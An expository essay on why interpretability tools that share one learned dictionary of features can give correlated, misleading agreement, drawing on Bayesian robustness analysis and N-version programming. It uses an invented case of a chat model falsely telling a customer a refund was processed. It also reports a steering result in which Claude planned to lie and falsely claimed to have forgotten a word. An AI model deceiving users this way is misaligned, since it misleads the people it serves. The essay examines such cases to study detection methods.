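# Correlated errors among interpretability tools that share one dictionary of features

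## What do feature inspection, attribution graphs and steering share?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what quantities a neural network represents internally and how it uses them to compute its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural evaluation, which looks only at outputs. Much of this work on language models depends on a learned *dictionary*, a large set of directions that researchers use to rewrite the model's internal numbers as sums of a few *features*. Some features seem to stand for recognisable things, such as a city or a type of programming error.

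Feature inspection, attribution graphs and steering all use a dictionary of features. *Feature inspection* means naming a feature based on the texts on which it is most active. An *attribution graph* shows, for one prompt, how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. *Steering* means changing a feature's strength while the model runs and observing the output. There is good reason to combine these tools. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a feature could respond consistently to something yet have no function in the model. Inspection would not reveal this, so they also use steering.

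Suppose a company's chat model tells a customer that a refund has gone through when it has not. Researchers inspect the features active during the reply and label one "deception" because the texts that activate it most strongly are about swindlers and broken promises. They then compute an attribution graph for the reply, in which the feature has a strong path to the word "processed". When they turn the feature down, the model answers that it cannot find a refund. The researchers report that three methods agree that the model was deceiving the customer.

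Suppose the feature is actually about reassuring a worried person about money. Swindlers often do this, so the texts that activate it most strongly would look the same. The feature would still appear in the attribution graph, and turning it down would still change the answer. All three results would be the same even though the label was wrong. Whether they count as three pieces of evidence or closer to one depends on what the tools have in common, so we need to look at how each tool works.

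### Why researchers use a dictionary

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes an output from the list and adds it back, so the residual stream at any point is the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. Attention layers move information between token positions, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *Activations* are the numbers at any of these places when the model processes a given text.

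A neuron (one unit of an MLP) typically responds to several unrelated things, so reading activations neuron by neuron mostly fails. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space can hold only a limited number of directions at right angles to each other, so some feature directions must overlap. Measuring along one of them then also picks up a bit of the features it overlaps with, which is called interference.

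A network can store two quantities in a single number if each is usually zero and otherwise positive. It stores one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. Since the two are rarely nonzero together, taking the positive part recovers the first quantity and taking the negative part recovers the second. As nonzero values become rarer, the share of variance that this kind of rule misses approaches zero, whereas Shi and colleagues report that every purely linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each quantity unexplained. The gap between linear and nonlinear recovery persists with many features and many dimensions. A linear map that recovers every combination needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of features, while sparse optimization needs only a linear width, up to a logarithmic factor.

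Nobody knows the directions in a trained network, though all of that assumes somebody does. A dictionary is an algorithm's estimate of them, learned from activations without a list of right answers.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The simplest dictionary is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which learns to take an activation vector apart and put it together again. Write x for the activation vector. Templeton and colleagues compute the activation of feature i as

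fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction, bᵢ is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction and b is another learned offset. A feature is therefore a pair of vectors, which need not point the same way. The encoder direction determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction determines what it adds.

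Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each feature's activation and so pushes the SAE to reconstruct each vector from few features; λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the SAE could otherwise reduce it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to match. Neither term refers to concepts or to what the model's later layers do with x. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is a proxy for interpretability and that they know of no ground truth to optimize instead.

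*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The difference between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, x − x̂, is the *reconstruction residual*.

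A *transcoder* has the same two-step form, but it takes in the input of an MLP and tries to predict the MLP's output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts transcoders, which "imitate MLP sublayers' input-output behavior", with SAEs, which reconstruct activations. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) write one pair of equations for the whole family. The first encodes from one place in the model, and the second decodes to another. If the two places are the same, the dictionary is an SAE.

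Only the function applied after the encoder varies within that pair of equations. ReLU is one choice. Another is JumpReLU, which outputs zero for inputs up to a threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged. Top-k keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each function is a *selection rule* that determines which few features count as active on a token.

A per-layer transcoder handles a single MLP. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ as

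ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k and D(k→ℓ) holds their decoder directions for layer ℓ. The reconstruction loss is ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² summed over layers, with y(ℓ) the true MLP output. The sparsity loss is λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ) summed over all features, where dᵢ strings together all the decoder vectors of feature i and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off, a feature that is already strongly active costs hardly more if it becomes stronger still, and the penalty comes closer to a count of active features.

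The reconstructions are decent but far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalized error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

### Inspecting a feature

To inspect a feature, researchers run the unchanged model over a large collection of text, apply the encoder to the activations, and record how active the feature is at every token. They read the passages where it is most active, usually along with a sample of passages where it is less active. They also multiply the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, to list the output tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses. A person or another language model then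 writes a label based on the passages and the token list.

For a handful of features, Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus score roughly 1,000 activations of each against the proposed description. For a feature they called "Golden Gate Bridge", nearly all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks. This is good evidence about where the feature is active in the kind of text they sampled. It is almost entirely evidence about the encoder, because inspection uses the decoder only to list the tokens the feature promotes.

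Features in the middle layers are often abstract and hard to name from example texts. Ameisen and colleagues say that, to label such a feature, they may look at the features it connects to in the attribution graph. The graph then helps produce a label that is later used to interpret the graph.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model. Ameisen and colleagues build the graph from a *replacement model*, in which the transcoder's reconstruction takes the place of every MLP. When the replacement model runs on its own, small errors in one layer feed into the next and grow. Its most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer model on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial cases.

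A 50 percent match is too loose to explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a second version for each prompt, the *local replacement model*. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction at every layer and position. They then add these differences back as constants, which appear in the graph as *error nodes*. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the denominators the model uses to rescale its activations. Both keep the values they had on that prompt.

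The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original model exactly, but only on the given input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. This match doesn't show that the dictionary is good, because it comes from the error terms, which are defined as whatever the dictionary missed. Even a dictionary of arbitrary directions would give a perfect match, with very large error terms.

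What the freezing buys is linearity. The transcoder bridges each MLP, the other nonlinear parts are now constants, and so the effect of one feature on the input to a later feature's activation function is a plain product. For a per-layer transcoder, the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · (dₛᵀ J eₜ)

with aₛ the activation of the source, dₛ its decoder direction, eₜ the encoder direction of the target, and J the frozen Jacobian. The Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a change in the residual stream at the source's position and layer on the residual stream at the target's. With everything frozen, it is a sum over the routes through attention heads and residual connections. For a cross-layer transcoder, the formula adds up one such term for each layer to which the source writes before the target's layer.

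Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. The "deception" feature has activation 3 and decoder direction (1, 0). A later feature, "say 'processed'", has encoder direction (0.5, 0.5), and the stream carries everything between them unchanged, so J can be omitted. The dot product of the two directions is 0.5, so the edge is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The edges from all earlier nodes (features, input tokens and error nodes) add up to the later feature's *pre-activation*, the number that goes into its selection rule.

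A full graph can have millions of edges even on a short prompt, so researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of nodes about tenfold and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then group nodes with related roles by hand into "supernodes" and draw the final diagram, which therefore depends on the labels as well as on the calculations.

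Attribution graphs leave out parts of the model's computation. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the model's refusal came from. Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. For example, when a model completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph contains an edge from the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model located it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the graphs satisfying on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

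### Steering with a feature

Steering changes the running model. Templeton and colleagues split the activation vector x into the SAE's reconstruction and the residual. They set one feature to a chosen value c, leave the residual as it was, add the two back together, and let the later layers run on the result. They do this at every token position. A line of algebra shows what is left of the dictionary after this operation:

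x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

In steering, the other features and the reconstruction error cancel out, so the model receives its own activation vector plus a multiple of one decoder direction. The quality of the reconstruction therefore hardly matters. An SAE that explained only a tenth of the variance could still steer smoothly if that direction had an effect on the model.

The encoder has a smaller role. It supplies the current activation fᵢ(x) and sets the scale for c, which Templeton and colleagues express as a multiple of the highest activation seen in the SAE's training data. They typically tried multiples from −10 to 10 and found that interesting results usually needed values outside the observed range. At 100 times the maximum, the model tends to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated forever.

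"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports a real result similar to the invented case. When a feature labelled "secrecy or discreetness" was set to five times its maximum activation, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. In another test, Claude was asked to forget a word and falsely claimed that it had. With a feature for internal conflict raised to twice its maximum, it gave the word and explained that it cannot forget. The paper warns that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a change in output under strong steering does not distinguish between them.

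Cross-layer features need more care because adding such a feature's direction at each layer in turn would count part of the effect twice. The change at layer 2 may already cause some of the change at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching. They compute the altered MLP outputs once for a range of layers, hold them fixed there, and run the model normally from the end of the range. They also keep the attention patterns at their original values, so this form of steering leaves out some of the ways the model could respond.

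In the toy example, turning the "deception" feature from 3 down to 0 subtracts 3 × (1, 0) from the stream and lowers the pre-activation of "say 'processed'" by 1.5. This drop must equal the weight of the edge, because both numbers come from the product of the same two vectors. Ameisen and colleagues therefore look to effects further downstream for a real test of a graph.

### The parts in common

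A researcher could in principle inspect with one dictionary, trace with another and steer with a third. One reason to use a single dictionary is the compute needed to train each one. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a model of 9 billion parameters takes about 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. Most people use dictionaries that others have published, and there can be few to choose from. For GPT-OSS, an open model with 20 billion parameters, the package page of *circuit-tracer* lists one.

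The software also shares the dictionary by default. In the library of Hanna and colleagues, one object holds the model and its transcoders, and both attribution and intervention run on it. To steer, the user gives a layer, a token position, the feature's index and a new value. The index comes from the graph, where clicking on the node also brings up the texts for inspection. After the intervention, the library returns the new logits, along with new feature activations computed by the same dictionary's encoders.

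Hanna and colleagues tested the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They loaded a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, computed the attribution graph, labelled its features by hand and found some for Texas. A matching prompt about Oakland gave them features for California. Within layers 16 to 21, they then multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. The most likely answer changed from Austin (44%) to Sacramento (30%). The result is convincing, in part because Sacramento is such a specific answer. But the same dictionary supplied the features they labelled, the nodes they traced and the directions they added.

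The table below sets out what enters each tool.

| Part | Feature inspection | Attribution graph | Steering | Common to all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Determines the texts on which the feature is active | Gives the source activation and the target end of each edge | Gives the starting activation and the scale; measures effects on other features | Yes |
| Decoder | Gives the list of promoted tokens | Gives the source end of each edge | Gives the direction that goes into the model | Yes |
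| Selection rule | Separates active from inactive passages | Determines which features become nodes | Affects the starting activation | Yes |
| Label | Is the result | Names and groups the nodes | Supplies the expectation for the output | Yes |
| Prompt | None; a large text collection instead | One prompt | One or more prompts, often including the graph's | No |
| Original model's computation | Forward run, unchanged | Forward run, unchanged, then a backward pass with frozen parts | Forward run after a change | Same model, different use |

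Steering, in the bottom row, differs from the other two methods. Inspection and attribution both use the dictionary to process activations from an undisturbed run. Steering runs the original model forward after a change, and the effect on later layers depends on their own weights, which the dictionary's training never touched. Lindsey and colleagues accordingly treat effects on the model's actual output as their most important source of validation. They also fix their labels and groupings before they measure any effect, which stops them from fitting the story to the result. In the refund case, it is therefore a fact about the model that steering in this direction by this amount changed the answer, but the word "deception" still comes from the texts that the encoder picked out.

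## When does agreement between instruments count as evidence?

In the refund case, feature inspection, the attribution graph and steering all supported the claim that the model was deceiving the customer. How much this agreement should raise confidence in the claim depends on how often all three would support it if it were false. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the results if the claim is true, divided by their probability if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

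Suppose each tool gives a yes with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.2 when it is false (made-up figures to keep the arithmetic simple). A single yes then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If the claim started with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, a single yes raises the odds to 4.5 to 9, or a probability of 33%.

### Three yeses from one dictionary

What a second yes adds depends on how the results are linked. Two results are *conditionally independent* if one of them tells us nothing more about the other once we know whether the claim is true. With H for the claim and E₁ and E₂ for the results, this means

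P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) · P(E₂ | H)

and the same with "not H" in place of H. The results can still be correlated overall, since a yes from one tool makes the claim more likely and so makes a yes from another tool more likely. But the claim has to be the only link between them. Under this condition, as Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show, the likelihood ratios multiply. Three yeses then have a ratio of 4.5³, or about 91, and the claim that started at 10% ends at 91%.

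Now let the tools share a dictionary. When the claim is false, there is a probability q = 0.1 that the dictionary misleads in a way that makes all three tools give a yes. For a fair comparison, each tool on its own should be no worse than before, so its overall false-positive rate stays at 0.2. The dictionary accounts for 0.1 of this. In the other 90% of cases each tool gives a false yes independently at some rate f, and 0.1 + 0.9f = 0.2 gives f = 1/9. Therefore

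P(three yeses | claim false) = 0.1 + 0.9 · (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

P(three yeses | claim true) = 0.9³ = 0.729

The likelihood ratio is now about 7.2 instead of 91, and the claim ends at 44%.

If a claim is false and one tool gives a positive result, the probability that the shared dictionary caused the error is 0.1/0.2, or 50%. A second positive result then has probability 0.56, compared with 0.9 if the claim is true, so it raises the likelihood ratio from 4.5 to 7.29. After two positive results for a false claim, the probability that the dictionary caused the errors is 90%, and a third positive result has probability 0.911. This is slightly higher than the 0.9 for a true claim, so the third result lowers the ratio to 7.20.

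Further tools that share the dictionary cannot rescue the argument. If the claim is false, n such tools all give a yes with probability at least q, because a misleading dictionary is enough to bring it about. If the claim is true, they all give a yes with probability at most 1. So

likelihood ratio = P(n yeses | claim true) / P(n yeses | claim false) ≤ 1/q

For q = 0.1 the ceiling is 10, which would raise the claim's probability from 10% to 53%, but only if the tools never missed a true claim. The table varies q and keeps each tool's own error rates fixed.

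| Probability q of a shared error | One yes | Two yeses | Three yeses | Ceiling, 1/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 20.3 | 91.1 | none |
| 0.001 | 4.5 | 19.9 | 81.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 17.4 | 42.9 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5 |

Even a one-in-a-hundred probability q of a shared error halves the weight of three yeses. The column for a single yes is the same for every value of q, so testing each tool separately would reveal nothing about q. The value of q can also vary within a dictionary, which could be right about cities but wrong about deception.

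In this model, when q = 0.1, two yeses and a no have a likelihood ratio of 8.2, which is oddly higher than the ratio for three yeses, because the no proves that the dictionary is not forcing every answer. Real errors are surely less tidy, but agreement is still valuable partly because the tools could have disagreed.

### Shared methods and illusions of robustness

Psychologists have long had the same problem with personality tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes every test as a "trait-method unit", whose score reflects both the trait of interest and the method used to measure it. Two tests that use the same method can correlate because of the method alone, an effect known as *shared-method variance*.

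In the 1930s, researchers measured schoolchildren's traits by peer ratings and by a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by word association. Someone with only the peer ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest. Another explanation is that children rate classmates they like as both courteous and honest.

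Campbell and Fiske argue that separating these explanations takes several traits as well as several methods. Agreement between very similar methods shows *reliability*, meaning that the measurement is repeatable, while agreement between very different methods is evidence of *validity*, meaning that it measures the intended trait. They treat this difference as one of degree, and the three interpretability tools fall somewhere in between because their procedures differ but their encoder and decoder vectors are the same. The advice about several traits also applies to these tools. If the "deception" feature would pass all three checks equally well under the label "reassurance", passing them as "deception" is little evidence for that label over the other.

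Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, named the general practice *robustness analysis*. An investigator tries several independent ways of detecting or deriving something, looks for what stays the same across them, works out how far that sameness extends, and explains any failures. The practice is appealing because if each of m methods fails independently with probability p, all of them fail together with probability pᵐ. This calculation assumes independence, which software engineers later tested on separately written programs.

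Wimsatt's own example of pseudorobustness comes from evolutionary biology. Almost all of twelve mathematical models of group selection (natural selection acting on whole groups) implied that it would rarely matter. Michael Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles and found a strong effect. When he went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions common among them, each unfavourable to group selection. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made them all. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so bias towards a conclusion doesn't explain the agreement. Wimsatt blames their shared habits of simplification. Harris (2021) goes further in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, which criticises one defence of reasoning from agreement between models. Harris argues that the probabilistic independence this defence requires between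 models is unfeasible.

Agreement between laboratory instruments has also misled scientists. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with electron and light microscopes, in cells preserved by several methods and apparently in stained living bacteria. Biochemists purified mesosomes and studied their function into the 1970s. Partly because of new ways of preserving cells, most scientists eventually decided that the structure was an artefact. Stegenga and Menon use the case to show how evidence can look varied but share a source of error.

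Agreement between instruments can count as evidence even if they share some assumptions, as probably all methods do. A shared assumption does harm when there is a real chance that it is false, because its falsity could then explain the agreement. If two microscopes both rely on wave optics, this hardly matters, because wave optics is almost certainly right. It is likewise harmless that the three interpretability tools all rely on matrix multiplication. Their shared dictionary is a problem because it is an estimate, learned by training on a proxy for interpretability, and could be wrong.

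### Ruling out a rival explanation

Perhaps independence is the wrong thing to ask for. Schupbach takes this view in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, where his main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of one plant jittering in water. He then saw the same motion in pollen from other plants and in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. These experiments were far from independent, because they shared most of their set-up and a flaw in one would often have been a flaw in the next.

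On Schupbach's account, these experiments were valuable because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. Seeing the same motion in other pollens counted against the idea that it came from the unusual shape of the first plant's grains, and seeing it in minerals counted against a vital force in living matter. A new detection therefore adds support when the favoured hypothesis would explain a positive result well and a rival not yet ruled out would explain a negative result well.

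By this standard, the agreement among the three tools in the refund case counts as some evidence. The steering result is evidence against the hypothesis that the feature merely accompanies certain topics and has no function in the model. The attribution graph is evidence against the hypothesis that the feature matters elsewhere but not in this reply. Neither is evidence against the rival hypothesis that the feature is about reassuring a worried person.

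A better test would be to check whether the feature is active when the model truthfully tells customers that their refunds have gone through. A deception feature should be inactive in these cases, while a reassurance feature should be active. This test is informative even though it uses the same dictionary, just as Brown could keep the same microscope. It would be less useful for checking whether the dictionary lacks a feature for the quantity the model uses, since another reading from the same encoder might look fine whether or not that feature is missing.

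The two ways of thinking are connected, because q in the worked example is the total weight of the rivals under which every tool would give a yes. Adding a fourth tool that shares the error lowers the likelihood ratio from 7.2 to 6.6. If the added test instead has the usual rates of 0.9 and 0.2 and the dictionary's error cannot influence it, a yes raises the ratio to 32, which is more than any number of tools sharing the error could achieve here.

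### When one instrument beats two

Sharing an instrument can strengthen evidence as well as weaken it. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compared two positive results from one instrument with one positive result from each of two independent instruments. In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r and then always gives the right answer. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which gives a positive result with probability a regardless of the truth. They found that the results from the single instrument confirm the hypothesis more strongly whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than one half.

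If r = 0.2 and a = 0.2, the instruments are probably unreliable, and an unreliable one seldom gives a yes. With the hypothesis at 50% to start, one yes raises the probability that the instrument is reliable from 20% to 38%. A second yes from the same instrument raises it to 76%, since an unreliable instrument would give two yeses only one time in 25. If the two yeses come from separate instruments, the probability that each is reliable rises only to 46%. Agreement between one instrument's answers is therefore evidence that it is reliable, which strengthens its support for the hypothesis. The likelihood ratio for the hypothesis is 7.25 when both yeses come from one instrument and 5.06 when they come from two.

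This is a real objection to the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, the view that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. It might also seem to support the researchers in the refund case, who could say that the three tools probably wouldn't have agreed if the dictionary were bad.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that real instruments seldom fail by randomizing. If an economist computes a correlation from data unsuited to the question, running the same command again will give the same wrong result. Claveau therefore replaces the randomizer with a source that is biased towards yes with probability a, and otherwise towards no, and that keeps the same bias every time. The same values of r and a then give a very different result.

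| Source of the two yeses | Unreliable instruments answer at random | Unreliable instruments have a fixed bias |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent instruments | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| One instrument, used twice | 7.25 | 2.25 |

A single yes also gives a ratio of 2.25. Once a biased instrument has given one yes, its second is certain, so the second adds no evidence. This is the same shared error as before, with q equal to a(1 − r), the probability of a bias towards yes.

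The OPERA experiment appeared to measure neutrinos travelling faster than light. Claveau argues that physicists would have been indifferent to a rerun with the same equipment, because they already suspected an unknown systematic error. A second experiment, ICARUS, was only partly independent because it used the same neutrino beam, but it had a different detector. The official explanation of the anomaly was a defect in OPERA's detector, which the two experiments did not share.

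In the model from Claveau's reply, more independence can still weaken confirmation when two sources share some possible faults but not others, but only if each source has less than an 18% chance of being reliable. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier then found that the thesis can also fail with much more reliable sources, when the reports concern different consequences of the hypothesis. In one of their cases, a single source has a 75% chance of being reliable, and each consequence has a probability of 33% if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. A yes on one consequence raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%, but a yes on another lowers it to 67%. Both consequences are unlikely to hold together even if the hypothesis is true, so a bias towards yes becomes the better explanation, and its probability rises from 8% to 39% after the first yes and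 to 67% after the second.

That arrangement is closer to the refund case than a repeated measurement is. The hypothesis that the model is deceiving the customer has separate consequences for the texts that activate the feature, the paths in the graph and the effect of steering, but the reports on all three depend on one dictionary, which may be faulty. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

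Fixed bias is also an idealization. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes consider sources that lean towards yes but can still give a no. In their model, the choice between repeating a study and varying it depends only on how well the biased and unbiased sources separate true hypotheses from false ones, not on how likely the bias was to begin with.

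Agreement between tools that share a dictionary is evidence that the dictionary is reliable only if an unreliable dictionary would be less likely to produce it. There is reason to doubt this, because the vectors are fixed after training, so inspecting a feature and steering with it use the same vector. Some agreement is guaranteed for any dictionary, such as the match between an edge's weight and the drop in the next feature's pre-activation, and therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. Other matches, such as a specific change in the model's answer, are not guaranteed, and experiments with partly random dictionaries can measure how often they occur when the dictionary is unreliable.

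### What the tools agree about

A likelihood ratio applies to a specific claim, so the same three results can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. "This direction affects the output" and "the model represents deception here" are easy to confuse because researchers use the same feature and plots to argue for both.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observations support claims about association, interventions support claims about the effects of changes, and claims about what would have happened on the same input need more than either. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If some activations predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the model may not represent it there. If changing the activations changes how often the model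 refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the test conditions, but this doesn't show that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work on new attacks.

Joshi and colleagues apply the same scheme to the tools themselves. If an automatic label predicts when a feature is active on new text, it has passed a test of association, but that test doesn't show whether the feature has a causal role. If disabling a circuit changes the model's behaviour, the circuit has an effect, but disabling other circuits might have the same one. Joshi and colleagues call the hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart an *equivalence class*. Their example is two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Looking at the filings and weighing them won't distinguish them, however often the two methods agree, but testing them with a magnet will.

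Methods can therefore agree perfectly without recovering the truth. Their agreement may only narrow the possibilities to those that would all have produced the same results. In the refund case, "deception" and "reassurance" are two such possibilities.

In the worked example, a shared error is unlikely for the claim that the direction affects the output, because steering runs the original model. Suppose q is roughly 0.01 for that claim. For the claim that the direction represents deception, a wrong label is enough to cause a shared error, so suppose q is roughly 0.1. The same three positive results then have a likelihood ratio of 43 for the first claim and 7 for the second. A researcher who starts out 10% confident in each claim would end up 83% confident that the direction affects the output and 44% confident that it represents deception.

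## What did N-version programming show about independent failure?

In *N-version programming*, several teams work without contact to write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all on every input and takes a vote on the output. If one program has a bug, the others should outvote it. Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed the method in the 1970s. The idea came from hardware, where spare components protect a system against parts that wear out. Three copies of one program would not protect against bugs, because all three would have the same ones. The danger is a *common-mode failure*, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail together from one cause.

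The promised reliability depends heavily on the programs failing independently. Butler and Finelli (1991) show this in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* with three programs that each fail on one input in a million. The vote goes wrong when at least two of them fail. If they fail independently, each of the three pairs fails together with probability 10⁻¹², so the vote fails with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input per second, the probability that the system fails within an hour is then about 10⁻⁸. If the failures are not independent, that probability could be anything from zero to about 1% for the same three programs.

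Testing cannot easily settle which figure is right. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the programs fail independently would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

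Working out the right answers to thousands of test cases is laborious, so some engineers proposed running two programs and accepting as correct any output on which both agreed. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, point out that two earlier experiments had done this and so could have missed any error that both programs made. They designed their own experiment to test independence directly.

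Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The decision depended on fifteen conditions, many of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. For every input, each program had to produce 241 true-or-false results, including the launch decision.

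All the students worked in Pascal from a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They could consult textbooks but not discuss the project with each other. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each program got a different set of tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong.

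The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and even the worst program failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected under independence, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

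The common faults that Knight and Leveson found all involved programs from both universities, so a shared education doesn't seem to explain them. Out of a million inputs, one program from Virginia failed on 323 and one from Irvine failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, we would expect both programs to fail on about 0.3 of the inputs. Both failed on 323, so the Irvine program failed every time the Virginia program did.

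Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ in borderline cases. Another condition required the program to check whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is 0 degrees, or 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry. They didn't think the specification caused any of the shared faults. Some faults found in only one program were mundane, such as a missing assignment.

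One of their possible explanations is that compilers and tests catch random slips but leave behind misconceptions that many people share. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment on reactor software that fits this explanation. Faults in the common specification made up 12 of the 104 faults found in total, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Checking had improved the programs, but the remaining faults were more likely to be shared.

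### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly, because a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), on flight-control software in six programming languages. The researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of them was identical.

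Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults is a mistake, because a vote fails when programs fail on the same input, and this can happen even if their faults are different. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, some in entirely different parts of the programs. They found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence, and the published UCLA papers gave no failure rates.

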